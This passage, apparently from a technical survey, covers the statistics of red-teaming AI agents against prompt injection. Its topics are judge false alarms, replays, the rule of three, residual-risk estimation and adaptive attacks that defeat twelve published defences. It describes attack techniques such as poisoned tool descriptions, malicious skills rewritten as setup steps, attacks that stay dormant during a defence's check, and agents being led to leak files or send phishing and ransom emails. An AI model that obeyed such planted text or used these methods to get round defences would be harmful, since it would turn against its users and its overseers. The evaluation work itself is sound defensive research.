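Agents are also harder to evaluate because a judge can mistake a long run of tool calls for a completed task. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that model judges made this mistake on ordinary tasks, even when they had the full task specification. Testers can limit the problem by giving the model judge less to interpret. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) checks tool calls and sent emails with code, and asks a model only a yes-or-no question about one extracted piece of text.

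Human reviewers can resolve ambiguous cases, but their time is expensive, so testers often send them only the runs that an automatic judge has flagged. The reviewers can then catch false alarms, but not the failures the judge missed, because they never see those runs.

Some runs give the judge nothing to evaluate, for instance because the software crashed or the model's provider blocked the response. Noumi and colleagues found that testing tools often record these runs as failed attacks. They argue that the attack was working in a disproportionate share of them, so recording them as failures makes the agent look safer than it is. Testing tools should record these runs in a separate category.

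### What share of reported successes are real?

Suppose testers run 1,000 attacks, of which 5% truly succeed. The judge flags 90% of the successful attacks (its hit rate) and 30% of the failed ones (its false-alarm rate). These are Noumi and colleagues' illustrative figures for a keyword judge, not measurements.

- Of the 50 attacks that succeed, the judge flags 45.
- Of the 950 attacks that fail, the judge flags 285.
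- The testers therefore receive 330 reports, of which 45, or about 14%, are real.

Bayes' rule gives the general formula. If p is the share of attacks that truly succeed, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of reports that are real = p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f).

The result is so low because failed attacks outnumber successful ones 19 to 1, which gives the judge many more chances to raise a false alarm than to detect a real success. With the same 5% of attacks succeeding, the error rates estimated in *ATTCK-R* would mean that 27% of reported successes are real. A state check with a 90% hit rate and a 0.1% false-alarm rate would give 98%.

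False alarms also distort the attack success rate. The keyword judge in the example would report a rate of 33% for an agent whose true rate is 5%, and 30% for an agent that never fails. Judge errors also distort comparisons between agents. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each have a true attack success rate of 50%, and a judge that classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. The judge reports 46% for the first system and 60% for the second, because it makes more misses on the first and more false alarms on the second.

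Automated search makes false alarms more likely because it continues until the judge flags a success. If a judge has a 1% false-alarm rate and its errors are independent, a search of 100 runs against an agent that never fails has a 63% chance of producing at least one false alarm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

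### Confirming a finding

A second judge can remove many of the false reports. In Noumi and colleagues' example, it examines only the 330 flagged runs, with a hit rate of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. It keeps about 38 of the 45 real successes, losing about seven, and keeps 28 or 29 of the 285 false ones. The share of reported successes that are real therefore rises from 14% to 57%.

A second judge helps only if its errors are independent of the first's. The same model with a different prompt will tend to repeat the first judge's mistakes, and if the two make exactly the same errors, the second check adds nothing. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found kinds of request on which several judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. A better second check uses different evidence. For example, if the first judge read the office assistant's reply, the second should check the mail log.

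Testers should also replay the attack by resetting the environment and running it again on the same configuration. This exposes flukes, such as a result caused by a file left over from an earlier run, but not a judge that makes the same mistake every time. In *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, Ahmed and Abbas (2026) report finding such a mistake in their own campaign, which poisoned tool descriptions with hidden instructions. If a run passed some basic checks and its tool descriptions were poisoned, their judge labelled it an attempted hijack, or a successful one if the agent had used two or more tools. The judge didn't check whether the user had authorised those tool calls.

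The campaign's 10,200 runs were exact repeats of only 180 distinct requests, and every repeat of a request got the same verdict. Ahmed and Abbas then wrote a new judge that couldn't see which descriptions were poisoned. Of 74 requests with an attack label, 58 were ordinary authorised work. Only four involved an unauthorised action, which was sending out a protected note in three cases and forwarding a weather report in the other.

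A control run, with the same task but no attack, helps establish whether the attack caused the failure. For each of the three leaked notes, the agent did only what the user had authorised in the matching run with clean tool descriptions. If the agent had sent the note in the control run too, it would still have a flaw, but the poisoned description would not explain it.

A failed replay doesn't refute a finding when the mail log shows that the agent sent the document. An attack that works one time in ten has a 35% chance of failing ten replays in a row. The tester should therefore keep the original log and report how many replays succeeded.

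### What does a repair prove?

Suppose an earlier version of the office assistant sent out the contract in three of ten replays of the fake compliance notice. The developer makes a change, and the attack fails on the next try. That is very weak evidence that the change worked, because an attack with a 30% success rate fails 70% of the time. Ten failed attacks in a row would be much better evidence, since that would happen only about 3% of the time if the change had no effect.

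Even then, the developer may have blocked one wording and left the cause in place. For example, all 15 attacks that Zhao and colleagues sent to OpenClaw through WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack groups succeeded with each of the five models they tested. They traced this to the software around the model, which passed on messages from any group member as if they came from the user. Filtering out those 15 messages or training the model better would not correct how the software labels the sender.

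A retest therefore needs three sets of attacks:

1. The original attack, repeated enough times to distinguish a repair from luck.
2. Close variants, which change the wording, the supposed sender, the file requested or the place where the text appears.
3. Fresh attacks on the same vulnerability class, from a new search against the repaired agent.

In Zhang and colleagues' study of OpenClaw skills, most of the malicious skills that failed in their original form worked once rewritten. One original listed a malicious package as a requirement, and the agent reported that the package was missing and stopped. The rewritten skill called installing it "Step 1", and the agent installed it. These cases did not involve repaired flaws, but they show that resistance to a known attack can be a poor predictor of resistance to its variants. The drop from 27.2% to zero in *LivePI* does not establish resistance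 to variants either, because the researchers tailored the defence to their attacks and then reran those attacks. They do not claim that it provides general protection.

The tester also needs to know why the attack now fails. *The Agent in the Middle* (2026) distinguishes between an operation that no longer exists, a mistake by the agent, and a permission check that stopped the action. A mistake offers no lasting protection, since the next version of the agent may not make it. Removing the operation may stop the attack but also prevent legitimate work, so the retest should include ordinary tasks, such as sharing a file with an outsider at the employee's request.

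### How serious is the weakness?

Noumi and colleagues argue that a yes-or-no verdict is nearly useless on its own, and recommend scoring several aspects of a finding separately. They cite a draft scale from Anthropic for jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a model to ignore its safety rules. The scale covers how much new capability the attacker gains, how broadly the technique works, and how easy it is to use and to discover. An attack that adds nothing to what public tools already offer gets the lowest rating, however easy it is.

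The severity of a weakness in an agent depends first on what an attack achieves. Reading a public calendar is less serious than reading contracts, and running the attacker's code may expose everything on the machine. Severity also depends on how much access the attacker needs. The OpenClaw group chat attacks only required the attacker to be in a shared group, while other attacks need a stolen password or an insider.

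The third consideration is whether anyone can undo the damage. A computer's owner can turn its firewall back on but can't reverse what happened while it was off. People usually can't take back a forwarded inbox or a cryptocurrency transfer.

An attack can prove that a weakness exists even if it rarely works. Zhao and colleagues tested only four attacks that used links to malicious code repositories, and all four succeeded on four of the five models. That is too few attacks to estimate a success rate, but enough to show that the agent can run a stranger's code. For the office assistant, a contract leak that any stranger can trigger by email is more urgent to fix than the deletion of a draft that the employee can restore, even if the leak happens in one run out of fifty and the deletion happens every time.

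## How much does a clean result prove?

The office assistant's testers ran 25 trials with each of 24 attack templates, and none of the 600 attacks succeeded. The true success rate could still be above zero, because attacks that occasionally work can fail 600 times in a row by luck. Testers can estimate how high the rate could plausibly be, but only under assumptions that agent testing often breaks.

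### The rule of three

Suppose every attack has the same probability p of succeeding and the trials are independent. The chance that all n trials fail is then (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. Statisticians find the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time, and call it the upper bound at 95% confidence:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 600 trials this gives 0.498%. A shortcut, the rule of three, is to divide 3 by the number of trials, which gives 0.5%. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand described it in a medical journal in 1983.

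"95% confidence" doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 0.5%. It means that if the true rate were above 0.5%, fewer than 5% of such campaigns would come out clean. Lower rates often escape detection:

| True success rate | Chance that all 600 trials are clean | Expected successes in 10,000 hostile emails |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 100 |
| 0.5% | 5% | 50 |
| 0.1% | 55% | 10 |
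| 0.01% | 94% | 1 |

An assistant that leaks a document once in 1,000 attacks would pass this campaign more often than not. Even the 0.5% bound isn't very reassuring for a widely used product. If its customers receive 10,000 hostile emails of these kinds, a 0.5% success rate means 50 leaks.

The bound also applies only to the average over the 24 templates. Suppose the forged reply from a colleague works 5% of the time and the other 23 templates never work. The average rate is then about 0.2%, and the campaign has a 28% chance of recording no successful attacks. But an attacker who sends only forged replies will succeed 5% of the time, ten times the bound. For any single template, 25 clean trials only show that its success rate is probably below 11%.

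The bound does not cover attacks unlike any of the 24 templates. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) explains the general problem. A flaw may affect only inputs that the test almost never includes, and those inputs may be most of what the system receives in use. In that case, no number of clean trials limits the failure rate in use unless the tester has some other reason to think that the test inputs resemble those the system will receive.

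### When trials resemble each other

The 600 trials are probably not independent. Two emails from the same template are similar, so if the assistant resists one it will probably resist the other, and the second trial adds less information than the first. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of trials per template, and ρ is the correlation between results within a template, which is 0 if the trials are independent and 1 if every trial of a template gives the same result. With 25 trials per template and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. Dividing 600 by 3.4 leaves about 176 effective trials, and the upper bound rises from 0.5% to about 1.7%. With a correlation of 1, there would be only 24 effective trials, and the bound would be 12%.

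The 1.7% is a rough guide. The design effect describes how much correlation increases the variance of an average. Using it here assumes that 600 correlated trials have the same chance of all failing as 176 independent ones, which isn't generally true. Kaur therefore recommends a model that represents the correlation directly, such as the beta-binomial, which lets the success rate differ from template to template. With the same correlation of 0.1, it gives the office assistant a bound of about 1.0%. The two methods give corrections of different sizes, but 0.5% is too optimistic under either.

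Testers can't measure the correlation from a clean campaign, because 600 identical results contain no variation. They have to estimate it from other data, such as a campaign against an earlier version that sometimes leaked. They can also reduce its effect by writing more templates. With the same correlation and the same number of runs, 120 templates with five trials each would leave about 429 effective trials and a bound of 0.7%.

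Published results don't always allow this correction. Kaur discusses Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 prompts led to a response worse than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and for one of the four prompts, about half of the responses were worse than the refusal. Readers can calculate that 1.2% of prompts failed, but they can't calculate the failure rate per response because the card doesn't give the number of bad responses.

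### How far should a clean result change someone's mind?

An upper bound doesn't tell a deployer how much more to trust the assistant after the campaign than before it. For that, Kaur uses a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result is under two hypotheses. One is that the success rate is unacceptably high, and the other is that it is some acceptable fraction of that, usually half. For a clean result,

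likelihood ratio = ((1 − high rate) / (1 − acceptable rate))^n.

Suppose the high rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%. After 600 clean trials the ratio is 0.049, so the result is about 21 times as likely from the acceptable assistant. A deployer who had considered the two rates equally likely should lower the probability of the high rate from 50% to about 5%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.74, and the same deployer should lower it only to 43%. The same number of clean trials proves less when failures are rarer, because both versions of the assistant would probably have passed.

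Solving the formula for n gives the number of clean trials needed for a given change in the odds. These are Kaur's figures, with the acceptable rate always half of the high one:

| Change in the odds | High rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| 10 times | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| 100 times | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

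The shift in odds a deployer should require from a clean result depends on the stakes. Suppose a deployer thinks that releasing a leaky assistant would do 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary delay, and that before testing, the assistant is as likely to be leaky as not. The clean result then has to shift the odds by a factor of 100. That takes 915 trials if the high rate is 1%, so the office assistant's 600 aren't enough.

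Kaur turns this arithmetic into two theorems. For any limit on the number of trials, there is a boundary failure rate above which some number of clean trials within the limit provides the required evidence, and below which no such number does, however varied the attacks. With a limit of 100,000 trials, the boundary is about one in 72,000 for a twofold change in the odds and about one in 11,000 for a hundredfold change. Kaur concludes that for failures rarer than the boundary, testers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and find another kind of evidence.

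When a failure is too rare to test for directly, testers can count a more common event that leads to it. The office assistant might try to attach a contract far more often than the contract leaves the company, because an approval step stops most attempts. If the judge counted attempts, testers would need far fewer trials to detect the problem. But a clean result would then be evidence about attempts, and the testers would have to assess the approval step separately.

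The theorems' conclusions depend on their inputs, and Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and that reliable estimates of real failure rates are scarce. The conclusions also depend on which hypotheses are compared, since two rates that differ by a factor of two are hard to tell apart. If the alternative to a 0.1% success rate is an assistant that never leaks, 600 clean trials give a ratio of 0.55 instead of 0.74, and a tenfold change in the odds needs about half as many trials.

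Showing that one version of an agent is safer than another takes more testing than showing that attacks on a single version rarely succeed. Kaur calculates that 299 trials without a successful attack are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the attack success rate is at most 1%. Testers need about 3,679 trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new version has cut the rate from 1% to 0.5%.

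### A clean result against a single failure

Kaur also finds that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. Whether it is depends on how common failures would be. For 600 trials, the same method gives these odds:

| Rates compared | A clean result favours | One success favours |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | the lower rate, 21 to 1 | the lower rate, 10 to 1 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | the lower rate, 1.8 to 1 | the higher rate, 1.1 to 1 |
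| 0.1% and 0.05% | the lower rate, 1.4 to 1 | the higher rate, 1.5 to 1 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | the lower rate, 1.03 to 1 | the higher rate, 1.9 to 1 |

In the first row, even a successful attack counts in the assistant's favour. An assistant with a 1% rate would leak six times on average in 600 trials, and one with a 0.5% rate three times. A single leak is fewer than either rate predicts, so it favours the lower one. In the second row, a single leak favours the higher rate and a clean result favours the lower one, with the clean result being slightly stronger evidence. The two results are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is roughly 0.69 divided by the number of trials, or 0.12% for the office assistant. Below that, a single leak is the stronger evidence, and for very rare failures a clean result provides almost none.

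The table only shows which of two rates is more likely. One confirmed leak still proves that the assistant can leak, so a developer who finds one in 600 trials has a flaw to fix, even though the result is some evidence that the rate is below 1%.

### Could the tester have found the flaw?

A success rate depends on the tester as well as the agent. Kaur therefore restates the likelihood ratio in terms of how often the whole testing procedure succeeds against a flawed system and how often it succeeds against an acceptable one.

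Suppose a team of testers breaks into 90% of flawed agents and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break into the office assistant, the ratio is 0.1/0.9, so the failure is nine times as likely if the assistant is acceptable. Kaur calculates that a fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean trials to provide equally strong evidence for a rate of 0.05% over one of 0.1%. If a team breaks into only 10% of flawed agents and no acceptable ones, the ratio is 0.9, and its failure should lower a deployer's estimate of the probability that the agent is flawed from 50% to 47%. If a team breaks into 90% of flawed agents and 90% of acceptable ones, its failure is no evidence either way.

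When an expert sends 100 attacks and shapes each one by the response to the last, the attacks depend on each other, so the whole campaign counts as one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different expert or random seed and no information from the first. Kaur thinks testers are most likely to exaggerate their evidence by counting such attacks as separate trials. If ten independent campaigns all come out clean, the exact formula only limits the chance that another would succeed to 26%. That limit is high, but it applies to a whole campaign, which tests the agent much harder than one email does.

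Developers can measure how often testers find a flaw by giving them a positive control, which is a system known to be flawed. The office assistant's developer could restore the earlier version that sent out contracts in response to a fake compliance notice, then give testers both versions without saying which is which. If the testers usually find the old flaw, their failure to find one in the new version is some evidence that it has none. According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build such systems but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. The flaw in the control also has to resemble the flaws that matter, since testers who find an easy flaw may still miss a subtle one.

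#### Four hundred attacks on one target

*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) shows how much testers' success rates can vary even when the target stays the same. Erdem set up a server with three deliberate weaknesses: a web shop open to SQL injection, a login with a weak password, and a file server that let anyone in. Four language models each attacked it 100 times, with the same instructions and up to 25 steps per run. Although the target was an ordinary server rather than an agent, the study is in effect a large positive control.

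| Attacking model | Exploited all three | Web shop | Login | File server | Exploited none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| qwen2.5-coder:14b | 25 | 44 | 42 | 79 | 21 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 69 | 83 | 98 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 69 | 63 | 61 | 31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 92 | 92 | 85 | 8 |

All three weaknesses were there in every run, but a tester who ran Qwen once would have had a 56% chance of missing the web shop's flaw, compared with 8% for Gemini. Running Qwen five times would cut its chance of missing that flaw to 6%, if the runs are independent. Skill also depended on the kind of flaw. GPT-4o-mini almost always got into the file server but missed the web shop's flaw in 31 runs, so a control with one kind of weakness can be a misleading guide to how well a tester finds another.

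Many of the runs failed for reasons unrelated to how hard the target was to attack. Qwen marked the job as finished too early in 52 runs, and GPT-4o-mini ran out of steps in 23. An outage at Anthropic cut short 39 of Claude's runs, and Claude fully exploited the target in the other 61. An early draft of the study incorrectly described the interruptions as refusals by the model.

These models are old by late 2026, and their instructions named the services to attack and the tools to use, so the percentages don't predict how well a current attacker would do against an unfamiliar agent. Erdem also ran Claude with more randomness than the other three, which makes the comparison between models less exact. But the study shows why a clean result needs to be reported with the attacker's measured success rate. The four models' chance of finding nothing on a server with three open flaws ranged from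 close to zero to 31%.

### Estimating what the campaign has not seen

The methods so far use only the number of successful attacks. The software testing researcher Marcel Böhme looks at what else happened during the campaign. His *Assurance in Software Testing* (2018) describes a meeting with a company whose fuzzer helps certify the security of medical devices. The certification scheme didn't specify how much fuzzing was enough or how much residual risk was acceptable. Residual risk here is the chance that the next test exposes a flaw when none so far has. The company's researchers decided when to stop mostly from experience.

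Böhme's alternative comes from ecology. An ecologist who catches insects in a rainforest can't catch every species, but the catch contains a clue about the missing ones. If many species turn up only once, there are probably many more that haven't turned up at all. If nearly every species has turned up many times, the next insect will probably belong to a known one. The Good–Turing estimate expresses this as a formula:

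chance that the next observation is new ≈ number of species seen exactly once / number of observations

The formula applies to software testing if each test counts as an observation and each distinct behaviour of the program counts as a species. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies it to a week of fuzzing libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads images. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths through the program had occurred exactly once. Dividing the number of paths by the number of inputs gives an estimated chance of about seven in a million that the next input would take a new path. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had occurred exactly once, and the estimate was below one in a million. No input had crashed the program. A first crash would count as new behaviour, so the chance that the next input causes one can't be higher than the chance that it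 does something new.

The same approach would work for the office assistant if the testers logged its tool calls, as VeriGrey does. Suppose each trial uses a randomly chosen attack, and the 600 trials produce 40 different sequences of tool calls, 12 of which occur only once. The chance that the next trial produces a new sequence is about 12/600, or 2%. To estimate how many sequences they have missed, the testers can square the number seen once and divide by twice the number seen twice. If six sequences occurred twice, this gives 144/12, or 12 missed sequences, so the testers have found about 77% of the estimated total of 52. This formula tends to underestimate the number missed when many behaviours are rare.

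The 2% estimate is a looser limit on leaks than the 0.5% from the rule of three, which also assumes independent trials. It will be looser whenever more than three behaviours have occurred only once. The estimate is more useful for deciding when to stop testing, because it shows that the assistant still does something new about once in every 50 trials, which the count of zero leaks can't show. If a campaign had stopped producing new sequences, the testers would have more reason to end it or switch to a different method.

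One run can show several new behaviours at once, and counting each of them inflates the estimate. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give the example of an imaginary program whose 100th run enters a long, rarely used section, raising the number of code elements seen only once from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by 100 gives 10.21, which can't be a probability. They instead count the runs that contain at least one element seen only once. There are three, so the estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, this method's typical error was a fifth of the older method's. An agent tester who logs tools, steps and sequences separately should count runs in the same way, since one unusual run can add something new to all three lists.

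#### Conditions on the estimate

The estimate assumes that the next test comes from the same process as the earlier ones. Böhme gives the example of a fuzzer for Android apps that can't simulate a low battery. If a flaw appears only when the battery is low, the fuzzer will never find it, and the estimate of residual risk won't include it. The estimate applies to an attacker whose tools and resources are similar to the tester's or weaker.

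The estimate also covers only flaws that the judge can detect. The office assistant's judge would miss a contract summarised in an outgoing email, so the campaign may already have triggered that leak and recorded it as harmless.

The method still works when the agent's responses vary randomly, because it treats each result as a random draw. But state left over from one trial can change the result of the next, so Böhme recommends restoring the whole system to the same starting state before each trial, as the office assistant's testers did.

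#### What adaptive search does to the estimate

A grey-box search violates the first condition by design. It builds on inputs that led to new behaviour, so the chance of reaching a particular flaw can rise during the campaign. The libjpeg-turbo campaign used AFL, a grey-box fuzzer. Böhme's 2018 tests on six programs suggested that the estimates were still reasonably accurate.

Three years later, however, *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for black-box fuzzing systematically and substantially underestimate the risk in a grey-box campaign. An engineer who stops when the estimate reaches an acceptable level may have needed a campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach that level. The paper proposes new estimators that account for the changing odds.

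The Good–Turing estimate can be too high or too low, for different reasons. Lee and Böhme found it too high because counting many new elements from one run pushes it up. It is too low when the search is getting better at finding flaws, because it is based on earlier, weaker attempts. Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, note that adaptive search can bias estimates in either direction. They take short stretches of the campaign, during which the search changes little, and shuffle the order of the tests within each stretch so that the tests behave more like draws from a fixed process. For four of five programs, this predicted how fast the fuzzer would reach new code with less than about a tenth of the error of a standard method.

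Nobody has shown that these corrections work for agents. If a tester runs VeriGrey on the office assistant and finds no leak in 100 runs, the tester therefore shouldn't treat those runs as 100 trials from a fixed process. The 101st attack may be much better than the first. It is safer to treat the whole campaign as one trial and repeat it from the start.

### Can anyone extrapolate from tested to untested software?

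Some computer scientists doubt that estimates of this kind can be sound. Böhme takes up an objection that John Rushby made in the early 1990s. An engineer can test a bridge at a few critical points and predict how the rest will behave, because a slightly heavier load bends it slightly more. Software lacks this continuity. Changing one character of the input can send a program down an entirely different path, so a correct result for one input gives little reason to expect a correct result for a similar one. The same objection applies to language models, since a small change in an attack's wording can decide whether it works.

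It is easy to write a program with a branch that does something terrible but runs for only one input in a trillion. Millions of tests could come back clean whether or not the program had that branch.

Böhme has two replies. First, the statistics don't need continuity, because the Good–Turing estimate doesn't require similar inputs to produce similar behaviour. It uses only how often each behaviour occurred, and requires no assumptions about how many behaviours exist or how rare they are. Second, typical programs don't resemble the counterexample, and the estimators performed well when Böhme tried them on real software.

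The first reply is right, but it answers a narrower question than Rushby's. Good–Turing estimates the chance that the next randomly generated test will reveal something new. It doesn't establish that any particular untested input is safe. In the counterexample, the estimate would correctly show that random testing is very unlikely to reach the dangerous branch, but an attacker who has read the program's code could reach it on the first try.

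## Why can an agent that passed its tests still fall to an attacker?

The office assistant's testers estimated how often an email from one of their 24 templates gets the assistant to leak a document. A real attacker has no reason to use those templates. They can buy a subscription to the same product, try thousands of emails on their own copy, and send the victim only the one that works best.

Testers who replay a fixed list of attacks measure the average success rate of those attacks, but an attacker's success depends on the best attack they can find, which may not be on the list. Suppose one of 10,000 possible malicious emails always works and the rest never do. The average success rate is 0.01%, and a test of 600 emails picked at random would miss the working one 94% of the time. An attacker who finds that email by studying the assistant will succeed every time. Even a tight bound on the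 average rate therefore doesn't limit how often such an attacker succeeds.

This happened in August 2026 to Claude Code, whose Auto Mode replaces requests for the user's approval with an automatic safety check. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that a firm working for Anthropic ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then tried an attack designed for this target, and it worked roughly 60 to 80% of the time in a small sample. By the rule of three, 720 clean runs put the success rate below about 0.4%, or below about 4% if the ten runs of a scenario always agree. Both results can be correct, because the bound covers only attacks like the firm's 72 scenarios, and Rehberger's was different.

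Testers can also use adaptive attacks, which they revise after studying how a particular agent or defence responds. When researchers have replaced fixed attacks with adaptive ones, success rates have often risen from a few percent to more than half.

### CAISI's experiments

In January 2025, CAISI published a demonstration in which it attacked an agent running Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models on AgentDojo. The model withstood known attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest of these attacks succeeded 11% of the time.

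CAISI and testers from the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of the user tasks in AgentDojo's office environment and kept the other tasks for the final test. Without that split, they could have produced an attack that relied on the details of a few tasks. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time on the tasks they had held back.

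The testers wrote the attacks for AgentDojo's office workplace, but the attacks also worked in the other three workplaces. An attacker may therefore need to know the model well but very little about the victim's setup. For example, someone could develop an attack on a trial account of the office assistant, with an invented mailbox, and then use it on a company whose mail they have never seen.

CAISI also found gaps in the harms that AgentDojo covered. It added attack goals such as running a program from an untrusted address, stealing all of a user's cloud files, and sending personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet. The testers frequently got the agent to do these things too. A developer who had tested only against the original list would have had no results for any of them.

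### Repeated attempts

Attackers can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

CAISI measured the effect of repetition on five goals:

- sending a harmless email to a stranger
- downloading and running a malicious script
- sending a stranger the user's login code
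- sending a phishing email to each person the user was meeting that day
- emailing the user's five largest files to a stranger, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom.

The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt at each goal to 80% with 25 attempts. The goals must have differed greatly in difficulty. If every goal had a 57% chance per attempt, the chance of 25 failures in a row would be 0.43^25, or less than one in a billion, and the success rate would have reached almost 100%.

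In a simplified example, an attack succeeds 71% of the time on four goals and never on the fifth, for an average of 57%. After 25 attempts at each goal, the success rate is almost 100% on the first four and still zero on the fifth, so the average is 80%. CAISI's real results did not divide this neatly, but some goals were well above the average and others well below it. Stealing the files was among the harder ones.

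A deployer therefore can't use the formula to predict the rate for 25 attempts from a published rate for one, so someone has to measure it. The average also doesn't indicate how much damage to expect. The malicious script had a high success rate and can give the attacker control of the computer, whereas the email to a stranger was harmless. CAISI recommends reporting the results for each goal separately for this reason.

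Later results show the same pattern. A single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time, so the formula would predict a 99% success rate after 25 attempts. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%. VentureBeat reports that it was 57.1% with Anthropic's safeguards on. Presumably, all 200 attempts failed in some scenarios, and in more scenarios when the safeguards were on.

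### Twelve defences and an attacker who adapts

CAISI's target was a model with no special defence around it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences that other people had built and tested. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. The team, which included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, achieved rates above 90% against most of the defences.

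Their automated attacks run in rounds, as TAP's do, with each round building on the best attacks from the one before. One version uses the target model's weights to choose the words. Another trains a language model to write attacks, rewarding it when they work. A third has a language model alter the most promising attacks over many generations. The researchers also ran an online contest in which more than 500 people wrote attacks by hand. For each defence, they chose the method that seemed most likely to succeed, and they manually checked the successful attacks to make sure these hadn't just exploited errors in the judge's scoring.

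| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the untrusted text so that the model can tell it from instructions | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an automatically optimised instruction | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Every case tested |
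| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detect suspicious text | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Detects suspicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret test task | Over 80% |
| MELON | Repeats the run with a different task and compares tool calls | 95% |

RPO and Circuit Breakers protect against jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, and the other defences protect against prompt injection. The Data Sentinel figure is the model's accuracy on the task the attacker substituted, which was about as high as with no defence.

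Fixed attacks had made these defenses look much stronger. When the researchers ran AgentDojo's standard attacks against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, success rates were as low as 1%. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on the same test bed.

One reason an agent can pass its tests and still fall to an attacker is that developers often build a defence using known attacks and then test it on known attacks. A model can learn to resist those attacks without becoming harder to fool in general. In most areas of machine learning, a system that does well only on familiar cases is still somewhat useful, but Nasr and colleagues point out that in security, real attacks will inevitably differ from the examples.

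Other failures came from the idea behind the defence. Prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request, helps if an attack distracts the model from that request. But the successful attacks, like VeriGrey's, presented the harmful action as a step the request required, so repeating it did not counter them. Many successful attacks looked like ordinary workplace text, so a detector strict enough to stop them would also have stopped a lot of legitimate mail.

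Keeping MELON's design secret would have slowed attackers only a little. This defence runs the agent a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request. If the agent makes the same tool calls in both runs, the calls probably came from planted text. A search for attacks succeeded 76% of the time without using any information about this second run. When the attack-writing model was given details of how MELON worked, it quickly found attacks that stayed inactive during the check, and the success rate rose to 95%. Cryptographers have assumed since the nineteenth century that the enemy knows how the system works, and Nasr and colleagues want developers to give testers the same knowledge.

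The researchers wanted to learn whether someone could break each defence, not how much effort that would take, so they allowed themselves a great deal of computing power. Their search against detectors could also use the detector's confidence score, which most real attackers couldn't see. The 95% for prompt sandwiching is therefore not the chance that an ordinary malicious email will work. VeriGrey, with about a dozen runs per goal and a different model, achieved 65.2% of its goals against the same defence. The percentages also can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers tested them on different tasks. The researchers still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks, so these results aren't a reason to remove one.

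On a selected set of scenarios and defences, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the people in the contest collectively succeeded in all of them. The comparison favours the people because it pools the efforts of hundreds of contestants against one program. But an agent on the open internet also faces many attackers, and only one has to succeed. A developer who has run only an automated search should expect skilled people to find attacks that it missed.

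All 12 defences rely on a model resisting malicious text or on software detecting it. None removes a tool or a permission, so the results don't apply to defences that limit what the agent can do regardless of what the model decides.

### A competition with 272,000 attempts

A much larger experiment compared models under attack by the public. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) describes a three-week competition run by the security company Gray Swan, with $40,000 in prizes. Participants chose from 41 scenarios in which an agent used business tools, wrote code or operated a graphical interface. They could plant text in one place, such as an email or a web page. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final reply. Participants didn't know which model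 they were attacking.

The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded, including at least one against each of the 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single message. Their reason is that participants had advantages most attackers lack: they could read the whole conversation before writing the attack, and they knew exactly which action they had to trigger. But "upper bound" seems too strong, for several reasons:

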